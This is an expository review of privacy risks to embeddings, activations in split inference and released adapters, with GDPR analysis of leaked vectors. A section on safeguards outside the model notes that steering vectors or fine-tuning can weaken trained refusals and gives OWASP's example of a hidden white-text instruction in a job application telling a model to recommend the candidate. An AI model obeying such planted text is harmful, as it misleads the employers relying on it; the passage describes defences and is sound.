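A defence may pass a privacy test only because the test is weak. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) want researchers to validate these tests as laboratories validate measuring instruments, by trying them on cases where the answer is known and stating the smallest leak each test can detect.

Kurilenko describes an earlier experiment in which vec2text recovered no complete document from rotated vectors, even after the intruder had largely undone the rotation with known pairs. But vec2text did almost as badly on the unprotected vectors, so its failure was weak evidence that rotation works as a defence. Zhang and colleagues report that noise makes vec2text less effective, so a noise defence that passes a test against vec2text may still fail against other tools.

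### Activations on their way to a server

Nobody needs to search stored activations or key-value caches by similarity, so ordinary encryption can protect them in storage and on the network without reducing accuracy. They are harder to protect when an untrusted server has to compute with them.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a system that keeps the model's first and last layers on the user's machine. The user's computer turns tokens into vectors, runs the first two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, and sends the activations to a rented server. The server runs the next 28 layers and returns the result. The user's computer then runs the last two layers and picks the next token. To measure leakage, Cunningham trained a small network to guess each token from its activation.

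| Layers on the user's machine before sending | Tokens guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

The test was small, with about 880 training examples and 221 test tokens, and repeated runs differed by up to 10 percentage points. The guessing network also processed each token without using the words around it. Cunningham therefore treats the figures as a lower bound. Fan and Wang's server, which had all the weights, recovered nearly everything after five layers.

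The design depends on the server not having the weights of the layers on the user's machine. Mistral 7B is public, so the user would have to fine-tune those layers and keep the new weights private. Cunningham did not test whether this is enough, and the results for fine-tuned models in *Shadow in the Cache* suggest it may not be.

The system produced about 9 tokens per second over an ordinary internet connection. The same home graphics card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens per second without sending any data off the machine. Splitting a model therefore makes sense only when it is too large to run at home. Cunningham compares the overhead of splitting with that of stronger protections.

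| Protection | Slowdown, by Cunningham's estimate | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 100 to 1,000 times | Any leak of information |
| Secure multi-party computation | 8 to 50 times | Any leak of information |
| Trusted hardware | 2 to 3 times | Anyone observing the computation |
| Split inference | 3 to 5 times | Raw text leaving the device |

In secure multi-party computation, several computers work on scrambled shares of the data, and none has access to the whole. Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. On these estimates, it is faster and more protective than split inference, but the user has to trust the manufacturer.

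*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies a secret rotation to the activations in split inference. Its model, ConjFormer, can compute on the rotated activations, so the server isn't given the original axes and can't directly look up the nearest known token vector. According to the paper, this doesn't rule out an attack that first recovers the rotation or learns to align the rotated and original spaces. Until someone tests such attacks, it is unknown how well the method protects against them.

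### Adapters and released weights

An owner can keep an adapter file encrypted until loading it, as with any other file. Deciding whether to publish it is harder. Brännvall and colleagues compare releasing a model's weights with offering a service that answers queries. Anyone who receives the weights can copy and examine them without limit, and the owner can't take them back. A service provider can control who sends queries and what the model may answer, and can shut the service down. The same reasoning applies to an adapter trained on private records.

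An owner who still wants to publish can train with differential privacy, which gives a formal guarantee but reduces accuracy somewhat, or test the adapter for leaks. Brännvall and colleagues describe how such a test can mislead. If it wrongly flags one record in a thousand and the training data contains 1,000 records, one flag is expected by chance. Two or three more would hardly stand out, although they could represent real people whose data had leaked. An average over many records provides even less information about any one of them.

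OWASP's list is not much help here because its 2025 edition dropped model theft as a separate category, according to Real Python. The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories.

### Safeguards outside the model

Steering vectors, adapters and further training can all weaken refusals that developers trained into a model's weights, which is the main argument for putting some safeguards outside the model. A separate program can check documents before the model reads them, check answers before they reach the user, and limit what an AI agent is allowed to do. Changing the model's internal directions doesn't switch any of these safeguards off. OWASP gives the example of a job application that contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to recommend the candidate. It advises companies to use software that ignores formatting and detects hidden text before the document reaches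 the model.

Such safeguards work only if the operator uses them, and someone who has downloaded an open model can run it without any filter. Filters are often models themselves, so attackers can mislead them too, as *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* showed. Some influences, such as the traits that subliminal learning passes on through lists of numbers, also have no visible sign for a filter to detect. Limits on an agent's permissions are more reliable because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

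### Are leaked embeddings personal data?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to a person who is identified or could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Whether an embedding is personal data may therefore depend on who holds it.

The leading case is EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and sent some of them, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) established that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not identify the people who wrote them. But the agency still had to tell those people where their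 comments would go, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

The case was about written comments, so applying it to embeddings requires interpretation. A clinic that embeds its own notes knows which patient each vector belongs to, so for the clinic the vectors are almost certainly personal data. The BayLfD, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, considers that data protection law covers turning personal documents into vectors for a retrieval system. Germany's data protection authorities have also published guidance on such systems, announced in the DSK's *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025).

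The best guide for a company that only hosts the clinic's vectors is the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, when one organisation processes data on behalf of another, whether the data is anonymous depends on the viewpoint of the organisation in charge. A company hosting the vectors for the clinic could not treat them as anonymous just because it can't read them.

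For a thief, the answer depends on what he could realistically do. Under the EDPB's draft, the abilities of cybercriminals may count, and perfect accuracy isn't required. A technique can succeed if it identifies a single person with enough confidence to treat that person differently. But the EDPB doesn't count it as identification when someone infers the salaries of all employees in an organisation, gets one right, and can't tell which. A thief with translated vectors may be in the same position, because he usually can't check whether a reconstruction is correct.

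The answer can also change after the leak, because the draft says that data becomes personal again if better techniques or new information make identification likely enough. It lists data leaks as one way this could happen. Kurilenko's results suggest that it might not take much, since a few dozen known pairs were enough to defeat a secret rotation. The draft was open for public consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026), so the final version may differ.

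### The case for openness

The similarity that exposes stolen vectors also has legitimate uses. *Transform Before You Query* relies on it to let people search a database without adopting the owner's encoder. Companies merging databases built with different encoders can use it to avoid embedding all their documents again, and it lets providers reuse monitoring tools on new models.

There is also a case for publishing attacks. Publication can help thieves, but a company can only measure its exposure with methods it knows about. The EDPB encourages experts to develop and share knowledge of re-identification techniques, because the people assessing anonymity have to keep up with them.

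Guarding stored vectors does not prevent legitimate translation between models or open research on how they correspond. Someone doing this work can usually run the same texts through both models and fit a map from the paired vectors, without needing another organisation's private embeddings.
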